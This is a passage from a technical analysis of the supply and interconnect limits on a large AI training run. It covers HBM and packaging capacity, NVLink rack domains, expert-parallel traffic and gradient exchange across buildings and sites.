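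SK hynix's position also weakens the argument about certification. By the early estimates that TechSoda cites, SK hynix supplies 60 to 70% of Rubin's memory, yet it can meet less than half of the requests it receives. Certification affects how the three makers share orders, but their factory capacity limits total supply.

Nvidia's decisions also suggest that memory is the limit. In August it reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix to supply more of its HBM4 in eight-layer stacks instead of twelve-layer ones. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, attributes the shift to heat and packaging yields as well as tight memory supply. Still, Nvidia would gain little from more, smaller stacks if it lacked the packaging capacity to use them.

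The supply of advanced logic chips is tightening too, because Rubin uses TSMC's 3 nm process, which is also used for phone and PC chips. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once capacity reaches its target, but it is expanding 3 nm further, with new factories due to start production in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan in 2027 and 2028, according to the call transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*.

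The evidence of a substrate shortage is weaker. In a question on the same call, an analyst listed ABF, the insulating film in the boards beneath large chips, among the possible constraints on AI, along with HBM, packaging and network lasers. This does not establish how large any shortage is.

### Packaging outside TSMC

Nvidia is providing billions of dollars for new CoWoS packaging lines at Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), a unit of Taiwan's ASE, according to one unnamed executive in a syndicated report that NDTV published in November 2026. Nvidia did not respond to the reporters, and ASE declined to comment. AMD has announced more than $10 billion of investment in Taiwan's chip industry, part of it for packaging at SPIL, ASE and a smaller company, Powertech.

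Most other alternatives will arrive later. Intel is preparing to increase production of its EMIB-T packages for customers' 2027 products. TSMC CEO Wei hinted that TSMC would help those customers if Intel could not deliver enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. GlobalFoundries has a $2 billion contract to make silicon interposers, which are only one part of a package, for TSMC in the United States, but it expects to increase output only in the first half of 2028. Powertech plans a joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore that could start production in 2028, and TSMC expects to begin packaging on rectangular panels around the same time.

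### What the reference run would take

The reference run needs one million packages, each with 288 GB of memory in eight 36 GB stacks, for a total of 8 million stacks. Packaging output is counted in wafers, so comparing it with the number of packages needed depends on how many fit on a wafer.

TSMC says it is already producing packages five times the size of a reticle field, or about 4,300 square millimetres. Only 12 square packages of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer. A Rubin package may be smaller. Epoch estimates the size of an interposer from the chips on it, allowing 11 by 11 mm for each memory stack. On that basis, Rubin's two processor dies, each close to the reticle limit, and eight memory stacks cover about 2,700 square millimetres. With no gaps between the chips, about 18 squares of that area would fit on a wafer. One million packages would therefore take between 56,000 and 83,000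 wafers, before assembly losses.

Epoch gives the size of the HBM market in dollars, so converting it to gigabytes requires a price. Epoch puts the total component cost of an H200 at $3,480. If HBM accounts for 52 to 63% of that, the H200's 141 GB of HBM cost $13 to $16 per gigabyte. At those prices, the $35 billion spent on HBM in 2025 bought 2.2 to 2.7 billion GB. This estimate is rough because prices differ between generations of HBM.

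About 60 logic dies close to the reticle limit in size fit on a wafer, and Epoch assumes that 50 to 85% of dies made on advanced processes work. The run needs two million working dies.

| Input | Needed for the reference run | World output in 2025 | Run's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 39,000–67,000 wafers | 1.4 million wafers | 3–5% |
| CoWoS packaging | 56,000–83,000 wafers | about 600,000 wafers | 9–14% |
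| HBM | 288 million GB | 2.2–2.7 billion GB | 11–13% |

The run's share has fallen since then. Epoch's year-end capacities imply about one million CoWoS wafers in 2026, and the run would take 5 to 8% of them. Forecasts for 2027 are higher. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month, and an estimate in Tom's Hardware is 227,000. At 200,000 a month, the run would need less than two weeks of output. HBM production has also grown, but the run's current share of it is harder to calculate because memory makers do not consistently report even their HBM revenue.

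Supply is therefore large enough for several clusters of this size each year, but a developer would have difficulty getting the chips when it wants them. Equipping the cluster within a single quarter of 2025 would have taken about half of the world's HBM supply for that quarter. The chips outlast a 90-day run, so the developer can use them for later models.

The 2025 supply of HBM would have been enough for about 8 to 9 million packages with 288 GB each, and the CoWoS capacity enough for 7 to 11 million packages of the sizes assumed here. The two supplies were so close that a modest expansion of one could leave the other as the limit, which helps explain why the bottleneck moves so easily.

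### Competition from inference

Developers also use these accelerators for inference, or running finished models for customers. The chips reread the model's weights for every new token and store values for the earlier ones, so inference uses a lot of memory per operation. According to 董's transcript of SK hynix's October call, the company's chief financial officer attributed a sharp increase in demand to AI systems that plan complex tasks and work on them for long periods. TSMC also expects AI agents to bring growth in both accelerators and the processors that run alongside them. Server processors and custom AI chips now compete for CoWoS capacity too, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* (2026).

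SK hynix expects cloud companies' capital spending to grow by more than 60% in 2027, but expects the supply of DRAM to allow growth of only about 25%. A company planning a large training run will have to bid against buyers whose budgets are growing faster than the memory supply, and give up the income its chips could earn from inference.

### Whether chips with less memory would help

Several training methods reduce the memory a run needs, but they do not directly increase the number of accelerators that can be made, because each chip comes with a fixed amount of HBM. If a developer fills only half of a Rubin's 288 GB, Nvidia can't use the other half in another package. The limit on accelerator production rises only if designers sell chips with less memory and developers are willing to train on them.

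Chip designers choose how much memory to put on each chip. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, AMD's MI455X has 432 GB, 50% more than Nvidia's Rubin. Nvidia is considering versions of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, with as little as 192 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. TechRadar found that Nvidia has also reduced the listed memory of its eight-chip Rubin server board from 2.3 TB to 2 TB, or about 250 GB per chip. It is unclear how far these reductions will go, since iXBT cites a report that most Rubin products will keep their twelve-layer stacks.

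Making stacks with eight layers instead of twelve yields 1.5 times as many stacks from the same number of DRAM dies. The price per gigabyte would probably be 10 to 20% higher, according to 이 in *"일단 물량부터 달라"…HBM 품귀에 엔비디아도 눈높이 낮췄다*. Samsung and SK hynix are reportedly preparing to produce eight-layer HBM4 for Nvidia from the second quarter of 2027. A shorter stack has as many data connections as a taller one, so the processor can keep its memory bandwidth while losing a third of its memory capacity. This trade-off suits developers who can fit their training state into less memory.

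Packaging would soon limit the gain. With eight 24 GB stacks per package, the 2025 HBM supply would have been enough for 11 to 14 million accelerators, but the CoWoS lines could have assembled at most about 11 million. Each additional stack also needs its own base die and assembly work at the memory maker.

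## Links inside the rack and the traffic of each layer

A B300 reads its own memory at 8 TB/s. It can send data to another accelerator in the same rack at 0.9 TB/s over NVLink, but to one in another rack at only 0.1 TB/s through its network port. Nvidia quotes NVLink at 1.8 TB/s because it counts both directions, and the network port at 800 gigabits per second. The difference in speed between the two links affects how developers divide a model, because tensor and expert parallelism, which exchange activations inside every layer, need the faster link far more than the gradient exchange does.

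### Bytes per layer

Tensor parallelism usually splits matrices in pairs. Each chip holds some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second, so it can carry its part through both multiplications alone. An all-reduce then adds up the partial results. A dense layer has one pair in attention and another in the block that follows, which makes two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Suppose *n* chips together process *T* tokens, each represented by *h* numbers of *b* bytes. With ring all-reduces, each chip sends

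8 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × *T* × *h* × *b* bytes per layer.

Adding chips divides the arithmetic among them but hardly changes how much data each one sends. A dense layer of width *h* has about 12*h*² weights. If *h* is 16,384 and the layer is split across eight B300s running at their 16-bit peak, the all-reduces take about a quarter as long as the arithmetic over NVLink and would take 2.4 times as long as the arithmetic over the network. Splitting the layer across 64 chips would raise the ratio to 2.4 even over NVLink. NVLink's switches can reduce the traffic by adding up the values as they pass through, so each GPU sends its data once instead of nearly twice.

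Yan, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, Nvidia's report on its training software, give the corresponding formula for expert parallelism. Here *T* is the number of tokens that start on each chip, *K* the number of experts per token, and *n* the number of chips that share the experts. In one all-to-all, each chip sends

*T* × *K* × *h* × *b* × (*n* − 1)/*n* bytes.

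The last factor excludes tokens whose expert is on the same chip. A layer needs four such exchanges, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The traffic depends on how many experts each token uses, not on the total number of experts.

For DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model with 256 experts per layer, Yan and colleagues divided the experts among 64 GPUs and kept each expert whole. They did this because splitting the experts' matrices with tensor parallelism would make each GPU send eight times as much data, if every token uses eight experts. It would also cut already small matrices into smaller pieces.

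### One layer of a sparse model

Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, has 384 experts per layer. Each token uses eight of them, plus a shared expert that processes every token. The layer is 7,168 numbers wide, and each expert has an inner width of 2,048. Sul, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Kittens*, timed this expert block on B300s with software they wrote at Stanford and Cursor. For 4,096 tokens per GPU on 64 GPUs, the traffic and arithmetic work out as follows:

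- At two bytes per number, a token's activations take up 14 KB. Eight copies come to 115 KB on the way out and the same on the way back.
- Each GPU sends 462 MB per exchange, which takes 0.51 milliseconds over NVLink and 4.6 over the network port.
- The forward pass needs 6 × 4,096 × 9 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 3.2e12 FLOP per GPU. At the 8-bit peak of about 5e15 FLOP/s, this takes 0.65 milliseconds.

| Expert block | Forward pass | Forward and backward |
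|---|---|---|
| Exchanges over NVLink | 1.0 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Exchanges over the network port | 9.2 ms | 18.5 ms |
| Arithmetic at the 8-bit peak | 0.65 ms | 1.9 ms |
| Whole block, measured in one rack | 2.5 ms | 6.4 ms |

Inside the rack, the exchanges take about as long as the arithmetic would at full speed, so good software can overlap much of the two. Over the network, the exchanges would take more than nine times as long. Attention adds some arithmetic to overlap with them, but far too little to cover that time. Sending the activations out at one byte per number would cut the forward traffic by a quarter.

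The ratio of arithmetic to traffic depends almost entirely on the inner width of the experts, because the layer's width and the number of tokens affect both equally. Suppose the reference run's model has 100 layers, each 32,000 numbers wide, and every token uses eight large experts. With 64 chips sharing each layer and 16 pipeline stages, each chip sends about 20 GB of expert traffic per step. That takes 0.022 seconds over NVLink and 0.2 seconds over the network port. Since the step lasts 1.2 seconds, much of even the slower transfer could overlap with computation.

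But developers tend to prefer many small experts, which give better results for the same arithmetic. If each token used 64 experts, each an eighth as wide, the arithmetic would stay almost the same, but each chip would send nearly 160 GB. Sending this would take 0.18 seconds over NVLink. Over the network port it would take 1.6 seconds, which is longer than the whole step.

### Switched racks and directly wired pods

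Nvidia's NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs and nine trays of switches. Every GPU has a link to every switch chip, so data passes through only one switch to reach any other GPU. All 72 GPUs can send at full speed at once.

Google's TPU pods link each chip to six neighbours instead of using such switches. The links run in both directions along each axis of a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges connect (a torus). Data for a more distant chip passes through the chips in between. Copper links join the chips within blocks of 64. Between blocks, data travels over optical fibre through switches that steer the light with small mirrors. Google sets these switches before a job starts, so it can assemble a grid of the required shape and leave out faulty blocks.

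A pod of Ironwood, Google's 2025 chip, has 9,216 chips, 128 times as many as an NVL72 rack. All-reduces work well on a torus because neighbours can pass the data around a ring, but an all-to-all uses much more link capacity because its messages often cross several links. An Ironwood chip can send 0.6 TB/s across its six links. In a block of 64 chips, a message takes three hops on average, which leaves each chip at most 0.2 TB/s for its own all-to-all traffic. In a grid of 4,096 chips, the average is 12 hops, which leaves at most 0.05 TB/s. A GPU in an NVL72 rack can send 0.9 TB/s to any mix of GPUs in the rack. The size of a TPU pod is therefore a poor guide to how many chips can usefully share a layer's experts.

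The dates and plans for Nvidia's systems in the table come from Nvidia's March 2026 roadmap. Bandwidth counts both directions.

| System | Accelerators in the domain | Bandwidth per accelerator | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Shipped from 2024 and 2025 |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 1.2 TB/s | 2025 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3.6 TB/s as announced | Second half of 2026 |
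| Rubin Ultra in the Kyber rack | 144 | Not in the roadmap | With Rubin Ultra |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576, in eight racks | Not in the roadmap | With Rubin Ultra |
| Kyber NVL1152 | 1,152, in several racks | Not in the roadmap | With Feynman, a later generation |

The meaning of the name NVL576 has changed. In 2025, Nvidia planned to put 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs in one Kyber rack by 2027, according to the technology site Wccftech. At the time, it counted each processor die as a GPU and planned four per package, so the rack would have held 144 packages, the same number as in the current plan.

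The NVLink bandwidth of the Rubin generation is also uncertain. The announced 3.6 TB/s would be twice the B300's figure, but Sul and colleagues put the increase at only 1.67 times, or 3.0 TB/s. They may have used a newer specification, since Hardwareluxx has reported that Nvidia lowered its figures for Rubin's NVLink and memory. With either number, bandwidth is growing more slowly than computing speed. Rubin's peak 8-bit speed is 3.5 times the B300's, so Rubin has to do 1.75 to 2.1 times as much arithmetic per byte sent to stay equally busy.

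### Measurements on small and large domains

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink, in nodes of eight GPUs. It spread each layer's experts over eight nodes, so most of the expert traffic had to cross the network. A token's eight experts would be on about five nodes if picked at random, but DeepSeek limited the router to experts on at most four. The software sent each token only once to each of those nodes, and the GPUs there passed it on over NVLink. The limit reduced network traffic but gave the router less choice of experts.

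*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, with 32 tokens per GPU, sending activations out and back would take 121 microseconds over a 400 Gb/s port but 6.7 microseconds over the links of a larger domain, the NVL72 rack. The calculation is for inference and assumes that the links reach their nominal speeds.

Measured differences are smaller. Yan and colleagues timed the exchange on GB200s in an NVL72 rack and on H100s in eight-GPU nodes, using layers with 256 experts and the same width as DeepSeek-V3's.

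| GPUs sharing the experts | GB200, sending tokens out | H100, sending tokens out |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 391 µs | 661 µs |
| 16 | 578 µs | 1,485 µs |
| 32 | 612 µs | 3,064 µs |
| 64 | 675 µs | 4,626 µs |

With eight GPUs, both systems use only NVLink, and the GB200s are 1.7 times as fast because their links are newer. With 64 GPUs, the H100s have to communicate across eight nodes, and the GB200s are nearly seven times as fast.

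Most of this advantage disappears in complete training runs. Yan and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit arithmetic at 1,048 TFLOP/s per GPU on 256 GB200s and 368 on 1,024 H100s. The GB200s were 2.8 times as fast per GPU, but their B200 chips have at least 2.3 times the H100's peak throughput. The GB200s ran at no more than 23% of their own peak, compared with 19% for the H100s.

The H100s came so close because their software paired the forward pass of one portion of the batch with the backward pass of another, so that one could compute while the other communicated. This reduced expert communication from 30–40% of the step to less than 5%. However, the communication program occupied 20 of each GPU's processor cores, which made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient. The overlap, which the GB200s did not need, also required extra memory.

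Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found that overlapping communication with computation sometimes made training slower, because the communication slowed the computation by more than the overlap saved. Their paper, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, describes software from the Allen Institute for AI for B300s in eight-GPU nodes. The team still reached 858 TFLOP/s per GPU with a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on 512 GPUs. Yan and colleagues reported 1,233 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 racks, which contain the same chips, and Nvidia has since raised that figure with newer software.

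The comparison overstates the effect of the domain. Tao and colleagues saved memory by recomputing every layer's activations, which reduced throughput by about a fifth in a separate test. Without recomputation, their speed might have been around 1,070 TFLOP/s. The models and software also differ, so the remaining gap cannot be attributed to the number of GPUs in the domain.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on one of its models, contains a closer test. On GB200 racks, a scheduler that ignored rack boundaries could spread a group of experts over several racks. Placing each group within a single rack raised throughput by 20%. The job was reinforcement learning, which also involves generating text, so the gain in pre-training could differ.

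Within a rack, spreading work over more GPUs adds little communication time. When Sul and colleagues timed a similar exchange, it took 475 microseconds with four GPUs and 638 with either 32 or 64. The full forward pass of the Kimi block took 2.6 milliseconds on 16 GPUs and 2.5 on 64. Software written for smaller domains made poor use of this. In nearly half the configurations tested, a simple program built from standard components beat all the specialised alternatives. Replacing the older software raised Cursor's training throughput by 41% on 512 GPUs.

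When exchanges are faster, other delays become important. Yan and colleagues found that the main limit on GB200s was the host CPU, which could not launch work quickly enough to keep the GPUs busy. In measurements by Sul and colleagues, the CPUs in GB300 racks took 1.5 to 3 times as long to start common operations as those in conventional servers.

### What would come after 72 GPUs

A larger domain would help the reference run mainly by giving each expert more tokens at a time. With 64 chips per layer, each expert receives about 156. If 512 chips shared each layer, the same 1,024 chips would form two stages. They could process their 100,000 tokens in eight portions and would be idle 11% of the time instead of 19%. Each expert would receive about 1,250 tokens, more than the 456 that a Rubin needs to reach its 8-bit peak.

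Such a domain is hard to build because electrical signals fade quickly at NVLink's speeds, and plain copper cables work only over a metre or two. All the GPUs therefore have to fit into one rack, which also has to power and cool them. The spine of a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack contains 5,000 copper cables with a combined length of just over two miles, or about 65 centimetres each. The Kyber rack will double the number of GPUs to 144.

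Optical fibre reaches much farther, but converting signals to light and back takes power. A B300's NVLink carries 14.4 terabits per second across both directions, so each picojoule per bit adds about 14 watts per GPU. If plug-in optical modules used 20 picojoules per bit, they would add about 290 watts per GPU, a fifth of the chip's 1,400 watts, and 21 kW per rack. At the bandwidth announced for Rubin, they would need twice as much power.

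The number of ports on a switch chip also limits how many GPUs a single layer of switches can connect. Each chip needs a port for every GPU, so chips with 72 ports can connect only 72 GPUs. NVL576 will have two layers. In a standard two-layer network, data passes through up to three switch chips instead of one, and giving every GPU full bandwidth takes about three times as many switch chips per GPU.

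Larger packages also make communication times vary more. *NUNA* (Green, Won and colleagues, 2026), a study done at AMD, modelled a future accelerator with four processor dies. A signal takes up to 0.9 microseconds to cross the package, almost as long as the 1 microsecond it spends in the scale-up network. A transfer takes 1.8 times as long on the slowest path as on the fastest. Placing data and programs near the right ports, and routing traffic through those ports, made inference 7% faster on average. The benefit for large pre-training runs should be much smaller because their messages are larger. In the reference run's 64-chip layout, each chip takes part in about 1,600 expert exchanges per step. An extra 0.9 microseconds per exchange would add only 1.4 milliseconds to a 1.2-second step.

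Co-packaged optics could reduce the power that optical links need. With a plug-in module, the electrical signal must cross a circuit board before it reaches the optics, and the module uses power to restore it. Co-packaged optics convert the signal beside the switch chip. Nvidia has adopted them for its Spectrum-6 switches, which have 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s each, but those switches connect racks over the slower network. NVLink within the rack still runs over copper. For NVL576, Nvidia plans to keep copper inside each of the eight racks and add direct optical links between them. It has built a working prototype of this design, called Polyphe, with GB200s.

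## Links between racks, buildings and sites

Accelerators in different racks communicate through the scale-out network, whose ports carry about a ninth as much as NVLink. How much this slows a run depends on how many bytes the chips send and how soon the receiving chips need them. In the layout used above for the reference run (64 chips to a layer, 16 pipeline stages, 1,000 copies of the model), each chip sends these amounts per step:

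| Traffic | Sent per chip and step | Time over an 800 Gb/s port | When the receiver needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert activations | 20–160 GB | 0.2–1.6 s | At once, in every layer |
| Activations between pipeline stages, and their gradients | 0.2 GB | 0.002 s | Before the next stage can process that portion |
| Weight gradients, by ring all-reduce | 78 GB | 0.8 s | At the end of the step |

### Which traffic can wait

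Gradients tolerate slow links best because they can travel while the chips compute. Pipeline traffic is next, then expert activations. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the same order at Meta. Tensor-parallel traffic there often doesn't overlap with computation at all, expert and pipeline traffic overlaps partly, and data-parallel traffic is large but mostly overlaps.

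The gradient exchange has two halves, each taking about 0.4 seconds. The reduce-scatter can run during the backward pass, and the all-gather of the updated weights can run during the next forward pass. If the reference run's chips compute at 60% of their peak, the backward pass takes about 0.53 seconds and the forward pass about 0.27. The reduce-scatter could then overlap completely with the backward pass, but at least 0.12 seconds of the all-gather would not overlap with the forward pass.

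Pipelining makes it harder to send gradients while computation continues. A layer's gradient is a sum over all portions of the batch, so it is complete only after the last portion is processed. If a pipeline stage takes each portion through all its layers before starting the next portion, it has almost nothing ready to send until the end. Software can instead run one layer for many portions in a row, so that the chip can send that layer's gradients while it works on another layer, but the chip then has to store more activations.

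### Losses as a cluster grows

Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues measured exposed communication in a controlled study at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-style model on H100s, using only fully sharded data parallelism. Each GPU received two 4,096-token sequences per step, regardless of how many GPUs were used.

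With up to 128 GPUs, most communication overlapped with computation. When the number of GPUs increased from 128 to 2,048, throughput per GPU fell by 37% but power per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts. The GPUs used almost as much power while waiting as while computing, so each token took about 50% more energy.

Most of this loss came from delay, not from the volume of data. One layer of such a model has about 200 million weights, or 400 MB at two bytes each. A ring of 2,048 GPUs splits this into 0.2 MB pieces and passes them on 2,047 times. Each piece takes only 4 microseconds to send at 400 gigabits per second, so the fixed delay of each hop is a large part of the total time.

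Tensor parallelism shortens the ring because, when two or four GPUs share each matrix, only a half or a quarter as many GPUs take part in each exchange of weights. At 2,048 GPUs, this raised throughput by 53% and power draw by 30 watts per GPU. If the percentage gain and the percentage loss have the same baseline, tensor parallelism recovered most of the loss.

MFU fell more steeply when the total batch size was fixed. With 32 texts per step in total, Fernandez and colleagues measured 40% on 16 GPUs and less than 15% on 256, even with the best division of the work they found. Faster chips also made communication harder to hide behind computation. The best MFU was 60% on A100s and 41% on H100s, which do more than three times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second but have only 50% more NVLink and memory bandwidth.

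A larger model and careful tuning give better results. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the training of Apertus, a dense Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, on up to 4,096 GPUs. Once the system was stable, communication became the main bottleneck. The software was sending gradients in many small exchanges, each with a fixed delay, so the team combined them into fewer, larger ones. The team also traced some slow exchanges to control messages stuck behind ordinary data, and gave the control messages a different priority.

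After these and other changes, Apertus kept about 80% scaling efficiency at 4,096 GPUs with a fixed batch of 16.8 million tokens. Each GPU processed 723 tokens per second, or roughly 30% MFU.

Data volume would matter more than delay in the reference run. Each chip holds about six layers' worth of gradients, at 6 GB per layer. A ring of 1,000 copies would cut each layer's gradients into 6 MB pieces, each taking about 60 microseconds to send. Faster ports would therefore help the reference run more than they would have helped the 7-billion-parameter model.

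### One network across several buildings

Meta connects more than 100,000 GPUs in nearby buildings as one network. Switches connect the racks in each "AI zone", a second layer of switches connects the zones in each building, and direct links connect that layer to its counterpart in every other building. Si and colleagues report that, compared with the delay between GPUs in the same rack, the delay is 7 times as long between racks in the same zone, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings.

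The upper layers are also oversubscribed, meaning the chips can send more data than the links can carry. At a ratio of 1:8, each chip gets an eighth of its port's speed if all send across that layer at once. Meta reduced the ratio between zones from 1:7 for Llama 3 to 1:2.8, and used the same ratio between buildings.

Training steps for Meta's Llama 4 models ran up to 12% faster with the company's communication library, NCCLX, than with Nvidia's standard library, NCCL. NCCL uses programs on the GPU to copy data into buffers, which occupies processor cores that could be doing arithmetic. With NCCLX, a thread on the host CPU starts the transfer and the network card reads the data directly from the GPU's memory. NCCLX also adjusts the amount of data in transit. At 400 gigabits per second and a delay of 85 microseconds, a link needs about 4 MB in transit to stay busy, but much more than that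 can cause congestion.

In *ScaleAcross Explorer*, Meta's later study of training over several buildings, Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report that 11.3% of the traffic in the 100,000-GPU system passed between buildings. For 99% of messages, the delay was at most 40 microseconds within a building and 85 microseconds between buildings. Meta placed whole copies of the model in different buildings, so that only data-parallel traffic had to travel between them. Pipeline stages could be in different zones, while tensor and expert parallelism stayed inside one zone. Li and colleagues describe GPU utilization as high but give no figure.

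Meta emptied five adjacent data centers and dug new fibre trenches to house a cluster of 129,000 H100s, according to Converge Digest, a trade publication.

Google has spread training over longer distances. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) report in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra in several data centers. They also describe three Google sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs and Omaha, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. They expected the four sites to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

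In April 2026, Google announced Virgo, a network that sends traffic through fewer layers of switches than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google announces innovations in mega-scale networking for the agentic era* (2026). Google Cloud says Virgo can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites. The reference run would therefore need at least eight such networks. IT Brief New Zealand reports a capacity of 47 petabits per second (Pb/s) between the two halves of one network, and notes that Google's older Jupiter network can join the sites. Google Cloud also claims "near-linear scaling" up to a million chips, but this describes what the product can do and is not a measurement from a training run.

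### Gradients or activations between buildings

A developer with two buildings can put complete copies of the model in each and send gradients between them. Alternatively, it can split every copy, with the first pipeline stages in one building and the last stages in the other, and send activations instead.

The volume of gradients depends on the number of parameters, *N*, and not on the batch. The volume of activations depends on the number of tokens in the batch, *B*, and the width of the layers, *h*. If both use the same number of bytes per value, and each token crosses between the buildings once in each pass, the two volumes are equal when

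*B* = *N*/*h*.

For the reference model, which has 20 trillion parameters and layers 32,000 numbers wide, sending activations and sending gradients take equal bandwidth at a batch size of 625 million tokens. Its batch is much smaller, at 100 million tokens, so sending activations takes less bandwidth. For a dense model of the same width with 2 trillion parameters, the two would be equal at about 63 million tokens, so sending gradients would take less bandwidth at the same batch size of 100 million.

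Li and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. Their production testbed consists of clusters of H100s joined by optical links, with spools of fibre up to 500 km long to imitate distance. They changed the oversubscription by switching links off. With all 48 links between two clusters on, the ratio was 1:1.33, and with only four on, it was 1:16. They ran a sparse model with 40 billion parameters on 128 GPUs in the testbed. Because other teams were using the testbed, they trained a dense model with 17 billion parameters on a separate cluster of 64 H100s, where they used software to limit the bandwidth between two imaginary buildings. They then extended the results to 100,000 GPUs with a simulator that tracks individual packets.

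| Test | Better traffic to send between buildings | Optimizer's gain over the production configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 64 GPUs | Gradients: 28% speedup at 1:16 | 0.12–64.62% |
| Sparse model, 128 GPUs | Activations: 49% speedup at 1:16 with 128 experts | 8.93–54.39% |
| Dense production workload, simulated on 100,000 GPUs | Gradients: activations equal or up to 6.6% slower | 1.04–8.10% |

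For the dense model, the choice between sending gradients and sending activations made little difference until oversubscription passed 1:4. The advantage of sending gradients also depended on batch size. It disappeared when Li and colleagues halved the batch from 176 texts to 88, and with still smaller batches sending activations was faster. In the sparse model, adding experts increased the volume of gradients but left the volume of activations unchanged.

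The last column shows results from ScaleAcross Explorer, a program that searches for the fastest way to divide a model over a given network. The percentages are reductions in step time. The largest, 64.62%, came from the 64-GPU cluster at high oversubscription and means that training ran 2.83 times as fast. Meta's engineers had chosen the production configuration for a better network, and its batch was small enough that sending activations would create less traffic. The program switched to sending activations and also used larger portions and longer runs of layers. With no oversubscription, it reduced step time very little.

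The gain was at most 8.10% in the simulation, which is more relevant to a frontier run. Meta's engineers had already chosen the better kind of traffic to send between buildings, and the remaining improvement came from using fewer pipeline stages inside each building.

Pipeline schedules can undo the advantage of sending activations. Meta's usual schedule gives each stage several groups of layers, which reduces idle time when links are fast. But each portion of the batch then passes through all the stages several times, crossing between the buildings each time. At ratios beyond 1:8, a V-shaped schedule was faster despite taking more computing time, because it avoids the return trips from the last stage to the first.

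Adding up the gradients within each building before sending them can reduce gradient traffic. This sped up the dense model by 6.8% at 1:16. But each building then needs a complete set of weights, and the extra memory forced Li and colleagues to halve the size of the portions. At lower ratios, the smaller portions added slightly more time than the reduced traffic saved.

### What distance adds

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre. Patel and colleagues calculate that a round trip between the US east and west coasts takes 43.2 milliseconds, a delay they consider hard to overcome in ordinary synchronous training, where all copies of the model update together. If the chips had to wait for only one round trip per step, the delay would be less than 4% of the reference run's 1.2-second step. But in one layout that Li and colleagues simulated, the software made 62 data-parallel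 exchanges per step. If each waited in turn for a coast-to-coast round trip, the delays would total 2.7 seconds.

Li and colleagues timed exchanges over their fibre spools at distances of up to 500 km. Exchange times generally grew in proportion to distance. Large messages used the links more efficiently because the sender transmitted more data for each delay. The exception was a 2 GB all-reduce among 16 GPUs, which needed manual tuning beyond 100 km.

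In the simulation of the 100,000-GPU workload, raising the delay between buildings from 50 to 1,000 microseconds (the delay over roughly 200 km of fibre) lengthened the training step by 7% when the buildings exchanged gradients and by 10% when they exchanged activations. These increases are for a network that loses no packets. With 0.02% packet loss, they were 30% for gradients and 93% for activations.

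Lost packets slow transfers so much because the standard protocol resends everything from the missing packet onwards. At 400 gigabits per second, with a delay of 1,000 microseconds, about 50 MB can be in transit. Meta's loss rate between regions is more than 20 times the rate within a building, so Li and colleagues suggest sending redundant data that lets the receiver reconstruct a missing packet.

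Network cards can also limit data rates. Some cards spread packets over several paths and track those still in transit, up to 512 per connection on an older Nvidia model. With 4 KB packets, each connection can have at most 2 MB in transit, so a delay of 1,000 microseconds limits it to 16 gigabits per second. Software can open more connections, but these use resources on the card.

### The reference run on two sites

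Suppose the reference run has half a million accelerators at each of two sites, with complete copies of the model at both. Each site first adds up its own gradients and then sends the sum to the other site. At two bytes per number, this is 40 TB in each direction, or 320 terabits. Spread over the whole 1.2-second step, it requires

320 terabits / 1.2 seconds ≈ 270 terabits per second (Tb/s) each way.

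The chips' network ports at one site add up to 400 Pb/s, about 1,500 times the bandwidth needed to send the gradients between sites. A link between the sites can therefore be heavily oversubscribed and still carry the gradients. Summing gradients within each site first is important because a single ring through all 1,000 copies would send 80 TB each way.

This calculation gives the minimum bandwidth, because the gradients are not ready at the start of the step. Sending them only during the 0.53-second backward pass would require about 600 Tb/s. Meta is building links with far more capacity. In its Prometheus cluster, the layer that joins regional networks is designed for 16 to 48 Pb/s per pair of regions, according to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026). At 16 Pb/s, the exchange would take 20 milliseconds, less than 2% of the step, even if none of it overlapped with computation.

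These numbers depend heavily on the batch size. With 4 million tokens per step instead of 100 million, the same chips at the same utilization would finish a step in 48 milliseconds. The gradients would be the same size, so the sites would need 25 times the bandwidth, or 6.7 Pb/s. A coast-to-coast round trip would take almost as long as the step. Updating the copies of the model separately and synchronising them less often would also reduce the traffic, but it changes the training method.

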